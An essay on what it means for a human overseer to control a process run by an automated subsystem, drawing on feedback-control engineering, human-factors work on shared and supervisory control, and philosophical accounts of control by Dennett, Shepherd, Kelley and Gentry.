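# Shared Control Between Humans and Automated Systems: Does the Overseer Control the Process?

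## Overseers, automated subsystems and the processes they govern

A household thermostat turns a furnace on when the room falls below the temperature set on its dial, and off again when the room gets slightly too warm. Someone set that dial, perhaps months ago, and has hardly thought about it since. Both the thermostat and the person can be said to control the room's temperature. The thermostat does all the switching, and without it the room would drift towards the outdoor temperature. The person chose the temperature that the thermostat maintains and can choose another.

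The same question comes up wherever people hand work to automatic equipment, which now includes cars, weapons and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance). An overseer, who may be one person or a group, sets goals for an automated subsystem, watches it, or can intervene in it. The subsystem governs a process, such as the temperature of a room, the speed of a car or the state of a code base. In ordinary speech, the overseer controls the subsystem and the subsystem controls the process. It is less obvious that the overseer therefore controls the process. Someone who says so may mean only that the overseer wanted the result, set things going, or could have stopped them, and it is not clear that any of these amounts to control.

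### How a feedback loop works

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses a thermostat to explain the precise terms engineers have for the lower half of the chain. The process is the house, and its output is the room temperature. The *set point* is the temperature on the dial. A *disturbance* is anything that pushes the output away from the set point, such as heat escaping through the walls and roof in cold weather. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the controller compares the measurement with the set point and turns the furnace on or off. *Feedback* is the measurement returned to the controller. In the chapter's example, the outside air stays at 50°F and the set point rises from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace heats the room to 65°F, then cycles on and off to keep it near that temperature without further help.

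"Controller" here means the single component that computes the signal to the furnace. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for anything that can drive something else into the states the controller has as goals, a definition close to one of Daniel Dennett's. In that sense, a person can be a controller too.

A toaster with a timer has no feedback. It heats until the timer runs out and does not measure the colour of the bread, so a thin slice burns at a setting that suits a thick one. Engineers call a system like this, whose action does not depend on its result, an open loop. A thermostat is part of a closed loop because it turns the heating on or off according to the temperature that the heating produces.

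Cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed, shows the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control in numbers. In the textbook's simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each per cent of uphill grade subtracts 5, so the speed is *y* = 10(*u* − 0.5*w*), where *u* is the throttle angle and *w* the grade. An open-loop version with a set speed *r* fixes the throttle at *u* = *r*/10. On level ground the car travels at exactly the set speed. On a 1% hill *y* = *r* − 5*w*, so a car set to 65 mph slows to 60, and the system does not detect the change. The closed-loop version measures the speed and sets *u* = 10(*r* − *y*), which opens the throttle further as the car slows. The speed is then *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101, and the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. However, even on level ground the car settles at about 64.4 mph. Designers commonly correct for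 this by raising the reference value slightly.

The driver enters these equations only through the desired speed, *r*. The hill enters as *w*, and the cruise control counters it by setting the throttle angle, *u*. The driver controls the car's speed if control means choosing what the speed should be, but the cruise control does if control means countering whatever would change it.

A loop also governs only what its sensor measures. The textbook describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fireplace, while somebody in the study is uncomfortably cold. It also repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap. The textbook uses the story to show that automatic control is sometimes better than manual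 control, but it could equally show that an overseer may get the set point he asked for without getting the process state he wanted. Some recent thermostats also use motion detectors to learn when people are at home and then choose the set point automatically, so the overseer no longer has sole control over *r*.

These terms don't determine who is in control, and the textbooks define control somewhat differently. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies another control textbook, defines it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. That seems to exclude open-loop devices such as the toaster, though engineers routinely speak of "open-loop control". *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* reserves "manual control" for a person controlling a machine, as in driving, and "automatic control" for systems that involve only machines. Its example of the latter is the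 thermostat, so by this definition the person who turned the dial is outside the control system.

### Manual, shared, traded and supervisory control

Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, draw the system's boundary wider to include the person. Their categories of control differ mainly in who runs the feedback loop. Under manual control the human runs it, as when a driver sees the car drifting and turns the wheel.

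Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. In early work on undersea robots, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes the passage with approval. Human and computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade it when they are active at different times. A driver shares control with a car's steering assistance when both apply force to the steering wheel. Both close the control loop through the same wheel, and each can detect how the other is trying to steer. An airline pilot trades control by handing the aircraft to the autopilot and later taking it back, so only one of them closes the loop at a time.

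Humans and machines can share control in different proportions. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) describes H-Mode, an experimental driving scheme with several settings. The human supplies about 80% of the control in the "tight rein" setting, and the machine supplies about 80% in the "loose rein" setting. In another setting, the machine has full control.

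Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. Abbink and colleagues restrict shared control to tasks that either party could perform alone under ideal conditions, and they exclude warning systems because a warning helps with perceiving but not with acting. Sheridan later used the term more loosely. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports his usage as meaning that human and computer control different aspects of a system at the same time. Whether control is shared or traded then depends on how one divides up the task. A driver who steers while the cruise control holds the speed shares control of the car, but has traded control of the speed to the machine and will take it back by touching the brake.

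Supervisory control is the arrangement that matters most for the chain of three, because the human no longer runs the loop that acts on the process. Hawley and colleagues trace the idea to Sheridan's interest in long-range space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. Sheridan's solution was to put part of the control intelligence on board. The general scheme in Sheridan (1984), *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, has a computer between a human operator and a controlled process, with two loops. In the lower loop, the computer sends commands to the process and reads measurements back. In the upper loop, the human gives the computer subgoals and reads its displays. The human plans, "teaches" the machine (gives it instructions), monitors, intervenes and learns from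 experience, and the person with the thermostat does most of this on a small scale.

Supervision also varies in degree. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale by Sheridan. At level 5, the computer acts on its own suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

These sources do not settle what exactly the supervisor controls. Sheridan's glossary defines a controlled process as one that "a human operator and/or another machine" forces to conform to a criterion, so the controller could be the human, the machine or both. Hawley and colleagues write that operators "monitor and control a computer, which, in turn, directs the controlled process". On this wording, the humans control the computer and the computer controls the process. But just before this, they describe the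 humans as controlling the process *through* the computer. An engineer designing displays can probably accept both descriptions, but they give different answers to whether the overseer controls the process.

Flemisch and colleagues come closer to addressing it. They define control as influencing a situation so that it develops towards, or stays within, the controlling agent's preferences. In their example, one person is carrying a small table and a second person takes the other end, so both control its movement. If a plain wagon replaces the second person, it only helps with the load, but a robotic wagon that senses and avoids obstacles shares control. Then an onlooker, without touching the table, calls out directions such as "turn around". If the carriers do whatever the onlooker says, the table goes where the onlooker prefers, so the onlooker seems to have control under their definition.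 Flemisch and colleagues admit that it is tempting to call this shared control, but they advise against doing so without explanation, because in technical usage the term mostly means physical control, for instance through a steering device. This convention is a sensible way to avoid confusion, but it gives no reason to think that the onlooker lacks control.

The framework of Flemisch and colleagues helps divide the question by separating control into an operational layer (keeping the table level), a tactical layer (the next manoeuvre) and a strategic layer (where the table is going and why). In this framework, supervisory control is a special form of traded control, which can occur on any layer. In the example they diagram, the human stays fully involved on the strategic layer, but on the lower layers the human only perceives and thinks while the machine acts. So an overseer might control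 a car's destination but not its steering. The framework leaves open whether controlling the destination is a way of controlling the car or only of controlling what the car is for.

### Cases beyond the thermostat and the cruise control

Camera autofocus is a popular example because the goal is easy to distinguish from the work of achieving it. The photographer chooses what should be sharp, and a motor moves the lens until it is. Some philosophers would treat the photographer and camera as one controller, others as two.

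The military case is a commander with a weapon that can select or engage targets by itself. The US Army's Patriot air defence missile system is roughly of this kind. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars it engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It engaged the missiles successfully but also misclassified tracks, which led to what they call an unacceptable number of engagements of friendly forces.

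The newest case is a user with an AI agent, such as a developer who asks an agent to fix a fault and leaves it to write and test the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's five supervisory stages to such developers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. A user in the "collaborator" role can take over the agent's work at any point, while a "consultant" can ask the agent for changes but does not take over the work directly.

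Descriptions conflict over how much control a user keeps after fixing an AI agent's goal and constraints in advance and letting it run. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats rising autonomy as a series of transfers of control from human operators to AI systems, which implies that this user has given up a good deal of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts an entity as in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, even through a system that runs the loop. The user could therefore be fully in control under this definition, provided the agent is reliable and the user can still reset the goal.

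### Why it matters who is in control

Both safety assessments and judgements of responsibility rely on the claim that a human is in control. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples. In aviation, the Cooper–Harper scale of 1969, which rates how well an aircraft handles, centres on the question "Is it controllable?" The question is reasonably clear when a pilot is flying by hand, but less clear for automated stock trading, where people decide what their programs should do and the programs then trade faster than anyone can follow. On May 6, 2010, such programs contributed to a "flash crash" in share prices, and new market rules followed. The chapter treats the crash as a case of insufficient control, although the programs had human users throughout.

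A similar difficulty arises in traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". A driver who supervises an automated car with folded hands may satisfy this rule if supervising the car is a way of controlling it, but otherwise breaks it. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues remark that the clause about animals opened a loophole, since a rider guides a horse without choosing where it puts its feet.

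The phrase "meaningful human control" came into use in the debate over autonomous weapons to tie the use of force to people who could answer for its consequences. The worry is that a human might be present and nominally in charge while nobody controls what the weapon does, which would leave nobody responsible. A civilian version of the problem arose in 2018, when a highly automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. A safety driver was on board to watch the system and step in. According to the chapter, the accident investigation centered on operator complacency and controllability. Blaming the safety driver for failing to control the car presupposes that someone in that seat had control of it, or could have taken control in time.

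## Control as the ability to drive something into a wanted state

Whether the safety driver in the Uber vehicle had control depends on what control is. Daniel Dennett defined it in *Elbow Room* (1984), which defends a modest kind of free will against the worry that physical causes settle everything people do. He needed a definition because his defence requires control to be different from causation. *Extended Control Systems* (Gentry, 2020) quotes the definition from the 2015 edition: A controls B exactly when A "can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants". Dennett adds that if A wants B in a state B is capable of, but A has no way of putting it there, then "to that extent A does not control B".

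The word "can" makes control an ability, which A may have without using it. A driver on a straight, empty road may leave the wheel alone for several seconds and still control the car, as long as turning the wheel would turn the car. Some other accounts, such as Joshua Shepherd's, define the exercise of control instead.

"Whichever" means that A must be able to drive B into any of a range of states, depending on which one A wants. Only B's normal states count. *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency* (Winning, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's remark that even a driver in full control cannot make a car go sideways or upwards. This does not count against the driver's control, since cars do not normally move like that. Rescher himself concluded that people control a thing only in some respect, such as its speed or its heading.

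Gentry points out that Dennett did not intend "wants" to limit control to creatures with desires, and suggests the wording "A has the goal that B move into state s". A camera's autofocus can then count as A, with the lenses as B and a sharp image of the subject as the goal. Winning warns that a careless definition would make the sun the controller of the planets, because its gravity holds them in regular orbits. Dennett's definition still excludes the sun, because it has no goal for the planets to be anywhere in particular.

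### Causation, feedback and the joystick

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causation and control are different. Someone who fires a bullet causes its whole flight but cannot turn or stop it once it has left the barrel. The operator of a remote-controlled aircraft can change its course at any point, even from miles away.

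I think a good marksman controls where her bullet lands only until she fires. She can hit whichever target she likes, which seems to be all that the definition requires, but once she has fired, what she wants no longer affects where the bullet goes. A claim that somebody controls something is therefore about a particular time, even when the sentence doesn't mention one.

Dennett uses a radio-controlled model plane to introduce feedback. The joystick can move the plane in every way it normally moves, but the owner of a new plane doesn't know at first what each push does. He has to learn by trying the joystick and watching the plane. Dennett makes a similar point with a drone pilot, who needs a joystick or knob for each degree of freedom under the pilot's control (each independent way the drone can move or change) and needs to find out what each push does.

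The owner uses feedback first to learn how the plane responds, and later to see where a gust has blown it and correct its course. The marksman learned to shoot on the range and needs no further information about the bullet in flight, as long as the air is calm and the target stays still. So feedback isn't part of the definition, but A usually needs it to meet the definition, and the need grows with the number of things that can push B off course.

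### The engineer's test for controllability

Engineers have an exact counterpart to "can drive B into any state", which applies to processes that linear equations describe. They write such a process as

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

where *x* is a list of the *n* numbers that make up the state of the process, *x*′ is the rate at which those numbers change, and *u* is the input that the controller chooses. The matrix *A* gives the effect of the present state on the rate of change, and the matrix *B* gives the effect of the input. (These letters have nothing to do with Dennett's A and B.) The process is *controllable* if, for every starting state and every target state, there is some input that takes it from one to the other in a finite time.

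Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 how to check this without searching for the input. One places *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*, side by side to form a single matrix and finds its rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. The process is controllable exactly when the rank is *n*.

The reason is that each column represents a direction in which the state can move. The input pushes the state directly along the columns of *B*. The process's own dynamics then carry that push into the directions in *AB*, and from there into those in *A*²*B*. After *n* terms no new directions appear. Some combination of pushes can produce any change in the state if these directions cover all *n* dimensions, but no input can affect a dimension they miss.

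Take a 1 kg cart on a level track without friction, and a motor that pushes it forwards or backwards with a force *u*. The state consists of the position *p* and the velocity *v*, with *p*′ = *v* and *v*′ = *u*. The force does not appear in the equation for the position, so one might expect the position to be beyond its reach. With a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

*A* = [0 1; 0 0], *B* = [0; 1], *AB* = [1; 0]

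and *B* and *AB* side by side give [0 1; 1 0], which has rank 2. The cart is controllable, because the force changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. To move the cart one metre and leave it at rest, the motor can push forwards with 1 newton for one second and then backwards with 1 newton for another second. The cart covers half a metre while it speeds up to 1 metre per second, and the other half while it slows down.

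Now take two rooms with no door or wall in common and a heater in only one of them. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the number of degrees by which each room is warmer than the outdoors, let each room lose heat at a rate of a tenth of that difference per hour, and let *u* be the heating in degrees per hour. Then *x*₁′ = −0.1*x*₁ + *u* and *x*₂′ = −0.1*x*₂, so

*A* = [−0.1 0; 0 −0.1], *B* = [1; 0], *AB* = [−0.1; 0]

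and the second column is only a multiple of the first. The rank is 1, and the pair of rooms is not controllable. Whatever the heater does, the other room cools towards the outdoor temperature at its own pace. The person at the heater does control the temperature of the heated room, so the answer to "does she control it?" changes with what "it" covers.

This test differs slightly from Dennett's definition. It puts no limit on the size of the input, so it would allow a motor of any strength and a heater that can also cool. It also shows only that a suitable input exists, so the new owner's model plane may be controllable in the engineer's sense even while he flies it into a tree. The test is stricter in one respect, because it covers every combination of numbers, whereas Dennett's definition covers only the normal range. If the unheated room is an open shed that is always at the outdoor temperature,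 the normal range of the pair is just the range of the heated room, and the person at the heater can reach all of it although the rank is still 1.

### Reaching a state and staying in it

Controllability is the ability to reach a state, not necessarily to stay in it. A steady push of half a newton takes the cart from rest to the one-metre mark in two seconds, and it passes the mark at 1 metre per second. The cart has then reached a state with that position and velocity, but no force can hold it there, because a moving cart leaves the mark. Holding a state requires an input that makes *x*′ zero, and for the cart this is possible only when *v* = 0. The motor can hold the cart at rest at any position, or it can hold any velocity while the position changes, as a cruise control does.

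The same is true of the two rooms if someone opens a door between them. Suppose heat flows through the doorway at 0.2 degrees per hour for each degree of difference between the rooms. The equation for the second room becomes *x*₂′ = 0.2*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂, the rank rises to 2, and a unit that can both heat and cool the first room could bring both rooms to 10 degrees above the outdoors at the same moment. It could not keep them there, because when the rooms are equally warm, no heat flows through the doorway to replace what the second room loses to the outdoors. To hold the second room at 10 degrees above the outdoors, the unit would have to keep the first at 15 degrees above.

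"Drive B into a state" can mean getting B into the state at a particular moment or keeping it there. A photographer needs the lens in focus when the shutter opens, and its focus a second later hardly matters. Someone who wants a warm room wants it to stay warm all evening. Dennett's definition can cover both cases if "staying near 20°C until midnight" counts as a state, but then getting the room to 20°C once is no evidence of control over what the person wanted.

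Feedback matters most for staying in a state. If a breeze pushes the cart forward with a steady 0.1 newtons while the motor performs the two-second manoeuvre worked out above, the cart ends up 20 centimetres past the mark and is still rolling at 0.2 metres per second. A feedback controller could instead measure the cart's position, pull it back with 10 newtons for every metre of error, and brake it in proportion to its speed. The cart would then come to rest one centimetre past the mark and stay there as long as the breeze blows. The rank is 2 with or without feedback, so it does not capture this difference.

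### Who fixes the normal range?

The definition works only if A's own powers do not determine the normal range. Otherwise, a passenger who can reach only the handbrake could claim to control the car, because slowing down would be the whole of the relevant range. Dennett's remark about frustrated wants rules this out. If the passenger wants the car to turn left, and the car can turn left but the passenger cannot make it do so, then to that extent the passenger does not control it.

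However, B's capabilities alone can't settle the matter. A car can catch fire, but a driver who can't set it on fire doesn't lack control for that reason. The case of jammed steering is also unclear. The car can no longer turn, so if its present capabilities determine the range of states that matter, the driver still controls it fully. But people would normally say that the driver has lost control, which suggests that they have in mind what such cars do when they work.

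Donald MacKay, in a passage that Winning quotes, argued more generally that what we call a two-way switch has two possible states only under a description that leaves out most of the detail. If we described every molecule and the whole history of forces on the switch, only one state would be possible. So the range of B's possible states depends partly on how people describe B, and they choose descriptions to suit their purposes.

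Many statements about control are incomplete until they specify a range of states, but they are not arbitrary. Once the range is set at 15 to 25°C in the living room, it is a matter of fact whether a given person can bring the room to any temperature within it. Two engineers may disagree about whether a pilot "controls" a damaged aircraft while agreeing on every manoeuvre the pilot can still make it perform, and they could list those manoeuvres instead of arguing about the word.

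### Luck, and wanting what will happen anyway

A person who does not know the combination of a safe can, in one sense, open it, because nothing stops him from dialling the right numbers. If "can" in Dennett's definition meant only this, a lucky guess would count as control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* excludes such cases by requiring reliable success, which chance alone cannot provide. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably, so nobody controls it. Dennett's "whichever" also excludes some such cases, because a man who has guessed one combination has no way of opening the safe after somebody changes it. The owner of the model plane, by contrast, gains control by learning which push produces which movement. "Can drive" therefore seems best read as the ability to pick the right input because it is the right input. Shepherd has a similar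 aim in requiring a success to come about in the way that such successes normally do.

The drawback of this reply is that reliability has no natural threshold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says the threshold depends on the context and on the people who set the goal, as when engineers require a machine to stay within its operating conditions 95% of the time. That seems right to me, although it means that two people with different standards can disagree about whether the same machine is under control and both be correct.

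The opposite problem arises when someone wants only what will happen anyway. Suppose a man wants the sun to rise tomorrow and never wants it to do anything else. The sun gets into whichever state he wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* excludes this case by requiring that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. Dennett's definition doesn't need that condition, because it requires that A can *drive* B into the state, and the man doesn't drive the sun anywhere. "Whichever" also has to cover what A might have wanted, and the sun would have risen even if the man had wanted it to stay down.

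*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats control as making a difference, and gives two conditions that capture part of this. In the case of raising an arm, the conditions are that I would not have raised it without the intention, and that I would also raise it in other similar circumstances if I had the intention. The wish for sunrise fails the first condition. But so does the intention of a driver who steers along the middle of a lane when the car's lane-keeping system would have steered the same course without her. She still controls the car if she could turn off the road and the system would let her. The two conditions are better for finding out whether a person's intention explains what happened on a particular occasion than for finding out what the person can bring about, which is what Dennett was defining.

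### Degrees of control

Dennett's phrase "to that extent" implies that A's control over B comes in degrees. The rank test gives only a yes or no, so it can hide large differences in how much control A has. The rank is 2 whether the door between the two rooms is open or closed with a crack under it, but warming the far room through the crack would take much more heat.

In *Control*, the philosopher Stephen Kearns distinguishes several ways in which control comes in degrees. His example is a tightrope walker, who is effective (he reliably does what he intends), makes fine movements, and controls his body and the rope to a large extent, in that many facts about them depend on him. Control over heating can vary in the same three ways. A heating system may reach the chosen temperature on nearly every day of the year or only in mild weather, its dial may allow half-degree steps or only "low" and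 "high", and it may heat every room or only the hall.

Kearns also defines control by degree. An agent controls a state of affairs to degree *N* if the agent's wants, intentions or similar attitudes cause it and make it probable to degree *N*. The causation must not be "deviant". Suppose a tightrope walker intends to drop into the net as part of the act, and the thought makes him so nervous that he slips. His intention caused the fall and made it likely, but he did not control it. Kearns admits that what exactly counts as non-deviant causation remains an open question. The definition applies only to what actually comes about, so it measures control being exercised and is of little help with the driver who leaves the wheel alone.

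Winning separates the degree of control from its effectiveness. Someone who drives to a pub, has several drinks and drives home has the same degree of control over the car on both journeys, because the steering works equally well and nobody else is driving. The control is less effective on the way back because the driver judges distances less precisely and reacts more slowly. Kearns would count effectiveness as one of the degrees, so the two disagree about terminology, but the distinction is still useful. A safety driver with a working brake who is looking at something else is well placed to control the car but uses that position poorly, and a single score for both would be misleading.

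A person's control can also be incomplete because someone else controls part of the same process, as in Rescher's example of a reservoir. The reservoir's outlet pipe has two valves, one behind the other, with a person at each. Either person can stop the flow by closing a valve, but neither can make water flow unless the other valve is open. As Winning reports, Rescher calls the power to assure a wanted result *positive control* and the power to prevent an unwanted one *negative control*. Each person has full negative control of the flow but only partial positive control. Together they have full control of both kinds.

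### Influence, power and prediction

Some definitions of control are broad enough to include any influence. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* gives two definitions from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Arbib defines control as choosing the inputs to a system so that its state or outputs change in some desired way, which is close to Dennett's definition. Krippendorff's definition includes any directing influence on a system's behaviour and treats every one-way communication as control of the receiver by the sender, so a weather forecaster would control everyone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast.

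Rescher distinguished control from influence by whether a person can definitely make something happen or definitely prevent it. Taking vitamin pills may make a cold less likely, but it does not give a person even incomplete control over catching colds. In Rescher's other example, a gambling house with a rigged roulette wheel controls the outcome if it can choose the number that comes up, but only influences the outcome if all it can do is make some numbers more likely than others.

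Taken strictly, this rules out too much, since even a skilled tightrope walker sometimes falls. Kearns's definition is too broad if every small gain in probability counts as a little control. I think a better test than certainty, suggested by the roulette example, is whether a person can select among the outcomes. A house that gets its chosen number on 95 spins out of 100 controls the wheel imperfectly. If the wheel is instead slightly tilted and always favours the same numbers, the house doesn't control the outcome of a spin at all, because its choice has no effect on which number comes up. Some cases fall in between, such as a wheel that responds to the house's choice on one spin in three, and for these giving the figure is more informative than choosing between the two words.

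Control is a kind of power, as Rescher's definitions imply, but people can have power over a thing without being able to control it in the respect that matters. Someone with access to the fuse box can turn off the heating on a winter night and make the room cold, and the people in it may have to do as he says. But he cannot set the temperature to 19°C or raise it above what the thermostat allows. He has negative control over the heating but very little control over the temperature. Destructive power is an extreme case. Someone with a sledgehammer can wreck a car, putting it into a state outside its normal range, even if he doesn't know how to drive.

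People can predict things they cannot affect. An astronomer can give the time of an eclipse decades ahead but cannot change it. Predictions can still help someone gain control. Dennett argues that people need to keep some of their thinking private to protect themselves from those who would control them, and that this doesn't require them to be absolutely unpredictable. An opponent who knows what a poker player will do with each hand knows which moves would produce the response he wants, even though he doesn't yet control the player.

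A person or machine can also control something without being able to predict much about it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, whereas a person who heats the same room with a timer has to guess how cold the night will be.

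## Whether a machine can be a controller, and whether it forms one controller with its user

A thermostat counts as a controller under Dennett's definition, because "wants" can refer to any goal. Philosophers of action have developed stricter accounts of control, mostly with people in mind, and a machine might fail to meet them. If a machine such as an autofocus camera does meet them, it and its user could be two controllers that each do part of the work, or they could form a single controller with a human part and an electronic part.

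### What it takes to exercise control

Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes Frankie, a baseball player who hits the tee more often than the ball at batting practice. After a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself, he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused the swing and the result matched it perfectly, but he exercised hardly any control over the home run.

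Shepherd explains what Frankie lacked with three conditions. An agent exercises control in the service of an intention, to a given degree, if:

- the agent's behaviour matches the content of the intention to at least that degree;
- the behaviour is within the agent's normal range, judged across a large and well-selected set of circumstances;
- the behaviour comes about by a causal route that normally produces the agent's successes at that level.

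The second condition requires imagining the same attempt with small changes. If the pitch had been 1 mph faster or an inch higher, Frankie would almost certainly have missed. Shepherd measures the control someone possesses by their success rate across such variations. In one example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a dart must land to count as a success.

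The rate also depends on which circumstances the set includes. An amateur may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly everywhere else. Shepherd calls a set well-selected if it gives an interesting measure of the agent's control, so people's purposes affect the choice of set, just as they affect which states of a car count as normal.

The third condition excludes some successes that the other two would allow. In an example from Gentry, a basketball player shoots and a large gust of wind carries the ball into the basket. Suppose the player makes most shots of this kind. The result matches the intention and is within the player's normal range, but the player's shots don't normally go in because of gusts. Another player whose shot rolls around the rim and drops out exercised more control, despite missing.

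This condition also addresses a question that Kearns left open, namely which causes count as "deviant". Shepherd treats "normal" as a statistical term. Kearns's tightrope walker slipped from nerves, and nervousness rarely leads people to do what they planned, so this is not a normal route to success.

Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* also gives three conditions. The *aim condition* is that the controller represents the movement as something to be brought about, and that this aim belongs to the controller and not merely to one of its subsystems. The *modal condition* is that the success is not accidental, so it would still have occurred had things been slightly different. The *explanatory condition* is that the aim helps to explain this non-accidental success, and that the rest of the explanation lies mostly in the controller's own body and mind, or in outside things the controller uses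 as means. Someone who feels her stomach gurgle and decides to digest her lunch fails this last condition, because digestion, though reliable, would have happened without the decision.

Kelley's modal condition allows two kinds of non-accidental success. One basketball player can make an ordinary free throw when she is tired, in cold air, or on an outdoor court. Another can choose to send the ball straight through the hoop, off the backboard or off the front rim, but only in very precise conditions. Both have significant control, though a success rate for a single intention would show only the first player's ability. Heaters can differ in the same way. One might hold a room at 20°C in any weather but have no dial, while another might produce any temperature on its dial, but only on mild, still days.

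The two accounts disagree about whether some accidents involve control. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and he lets go. Shepherd's third condition rules out control, but Kelley accepts that the climber has a little control, because the cause lay in his own body and mind and the same thing would have happened in a range of similar situations. The disagreement matters less for machines, because an engineer can usually say how a device was designed to achieve its goal.

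### How autofocus works, and whether it is control

Gentry adapts Shepherd's account to devices by replacing "intention" with "goal (or derived intention)". On this account, a controlling device must guide behaviour towards the goal, do so repeatedly in varying conditions, and process information about the thing it controls. Gentry argues that phase-detection autofocus, the system in many digital single-lens reflex cameras, does all three.

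Light enters through the lens and strikes a mirror, which reflects most of it up to the viewfinder. A small translucent patch in the mirror lets some of the light through to a second mirror, which directs it to a sensor. If the subject is out of focus, the sensor receives two separate images of it. The sensor compares them, and the further they are out of phase, the further the lens is from the right position. The system calculates the correction and signals the mechanism that moves the lens. It then compares the images again and corrects again if necessary. When the two images register as one, the camera beeps or shows a green dot. All this takes less than a second.

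Phase-detection autofocus is a feedback loop like a thermostat's, but it corrects a phase difference instead of a temperature error. It can keep a sprinter in focus as their distance from the camera changes, which is difficult for a photographer turning a focus ring by hand.

Gentry's evidence is the design of the mechanism. Shepherd's second condition would also require success rates. Someone could measure these by photographing runners at various distances and light levels and counting the sharp pictures. The rates would differ between cameras, and the same camera might do well in daylight and badly on a dim track. Like Bill's control over his darts, the camera's control over focus is a matter of degree. The third condition also applies to cameras. If the focus motor is dead and the lens happens to be set for ten metres, a runner ten metres away will come out sharp, but not because of the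 autofocus.

Gentry is less consistent about feedback. He first argues only that closed-loop devices have more control than open-loop ones, but later calls feedback necessary. The earlier claim is easier to defend. Without feedback, a toaster on a timer can still repeatedly brown slices of standard thickness in its normal way, so it meets Shepherd's conditions over a narrow range. Kelley also denies that control always needs feedback, and gives the example of a frog catching a fly with its tongue.

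### Does it matter that the goal came from the designers?

A camera's correction signal works as an instruction about how the lens should move, even if the camera has no goals of its own. Gentry accepts that the camera's goals are derived, because designers chose what the signal would do and therefore what it means.

Kelley is more hesitant, finding it unclear whether a heating and air-conditioning system can represent anything as to-be-realized and, if it can, whether the aim belongs to the system or to the person who built it. This matters because Kelley's theory is about action that succeeds by the agent's own standards.

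Assigning the aim to the builder is awkward because Kelley requires the controller to have the aim while the movement is going on. The builder of a heating system may be dead, or may never have heard of the house, and has no aim about this evening's temperature. Yet if someone opens a window, the system still works to bring the room back to 19°C. People also get goals from others. An employee whose manager tells her to keep the shop at 19°C still controls its temperature.

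The employee, unlike the thermostat, has made the goal her own and may mind if she fails. That difference may decide whether the thermostat *acts* or whether anyone could blame it. But it does not change how the thermostat responds to an open window, and control in the engineer's sense or Dennett's depends on that response.

The source of the goal matters more when the designers and the user want different things. Suppose a photographer wants a runner in focus, but the camera focuses on a railing in front of the runner. The camera worked as designed, since it was built to focus on whatever lies under the active focus point, but it did not achieve the photographer's goal. Shepherd's first condition measures control relative to a particular goal, so the camera may exercise a high degree of control relative to its built-in goal and very little relative to the photographer's.

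### Gentry's criteria for extended control

Gentry also argues that control can *extend*, so that a person and a device form one control system. Gentry bases this argument on three criteria, which are benchmarks rather than a strict definition.

One condition for a device to be a controller is that it processes information about what it controls and maintains control by itself. Autofocus meets this condition, but a tripod does not, even though it also helps produce sharp pictures.

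Another condition is that the user has a reasonable expectation of what the device will do. Gentry imagines a photographer who expects his camera to shoot fire at his enemies. The camera can still focus an image, but he and the camera are not working together on anything. What counts as reasonable can change if people modify a device. Some owners of Roomba robot vacuums have attached knives to them and made them fight, and these owners reasonably expect a fight instead of a clean floor.

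The remaining criterion is delegation. The photographer intends to take clear photographs, which requires focusing the image. When he engages the autofocus, he makes its operation depend on him, and it acquires the goal of focusing from his larger goal. Before that, the camera was only disposed to focus. Information then passes both ways, because the camera focuses where he points it and he can see in the viewfinder whether the image is sharp.

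The user does not need to know how the device works. Gentry points out that the owner of Dennett's model plane must know which way to move the joystick to make the plane roll, but not what this does to the machinery inside it. Similarly, photographers can use autofocus without having heard of phase differences. This seems right, since people also control their arms without knowing which muscles they are contracting.

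Gentry also argues that the user needs only to expect, not to know, that the device will do its job. Knowing would make the outcome more likely to match his goal but could not guarantee it, because the device does only part of the task. A slightly out-of-focus photograph may also match the goal closely enough to count as controlled.

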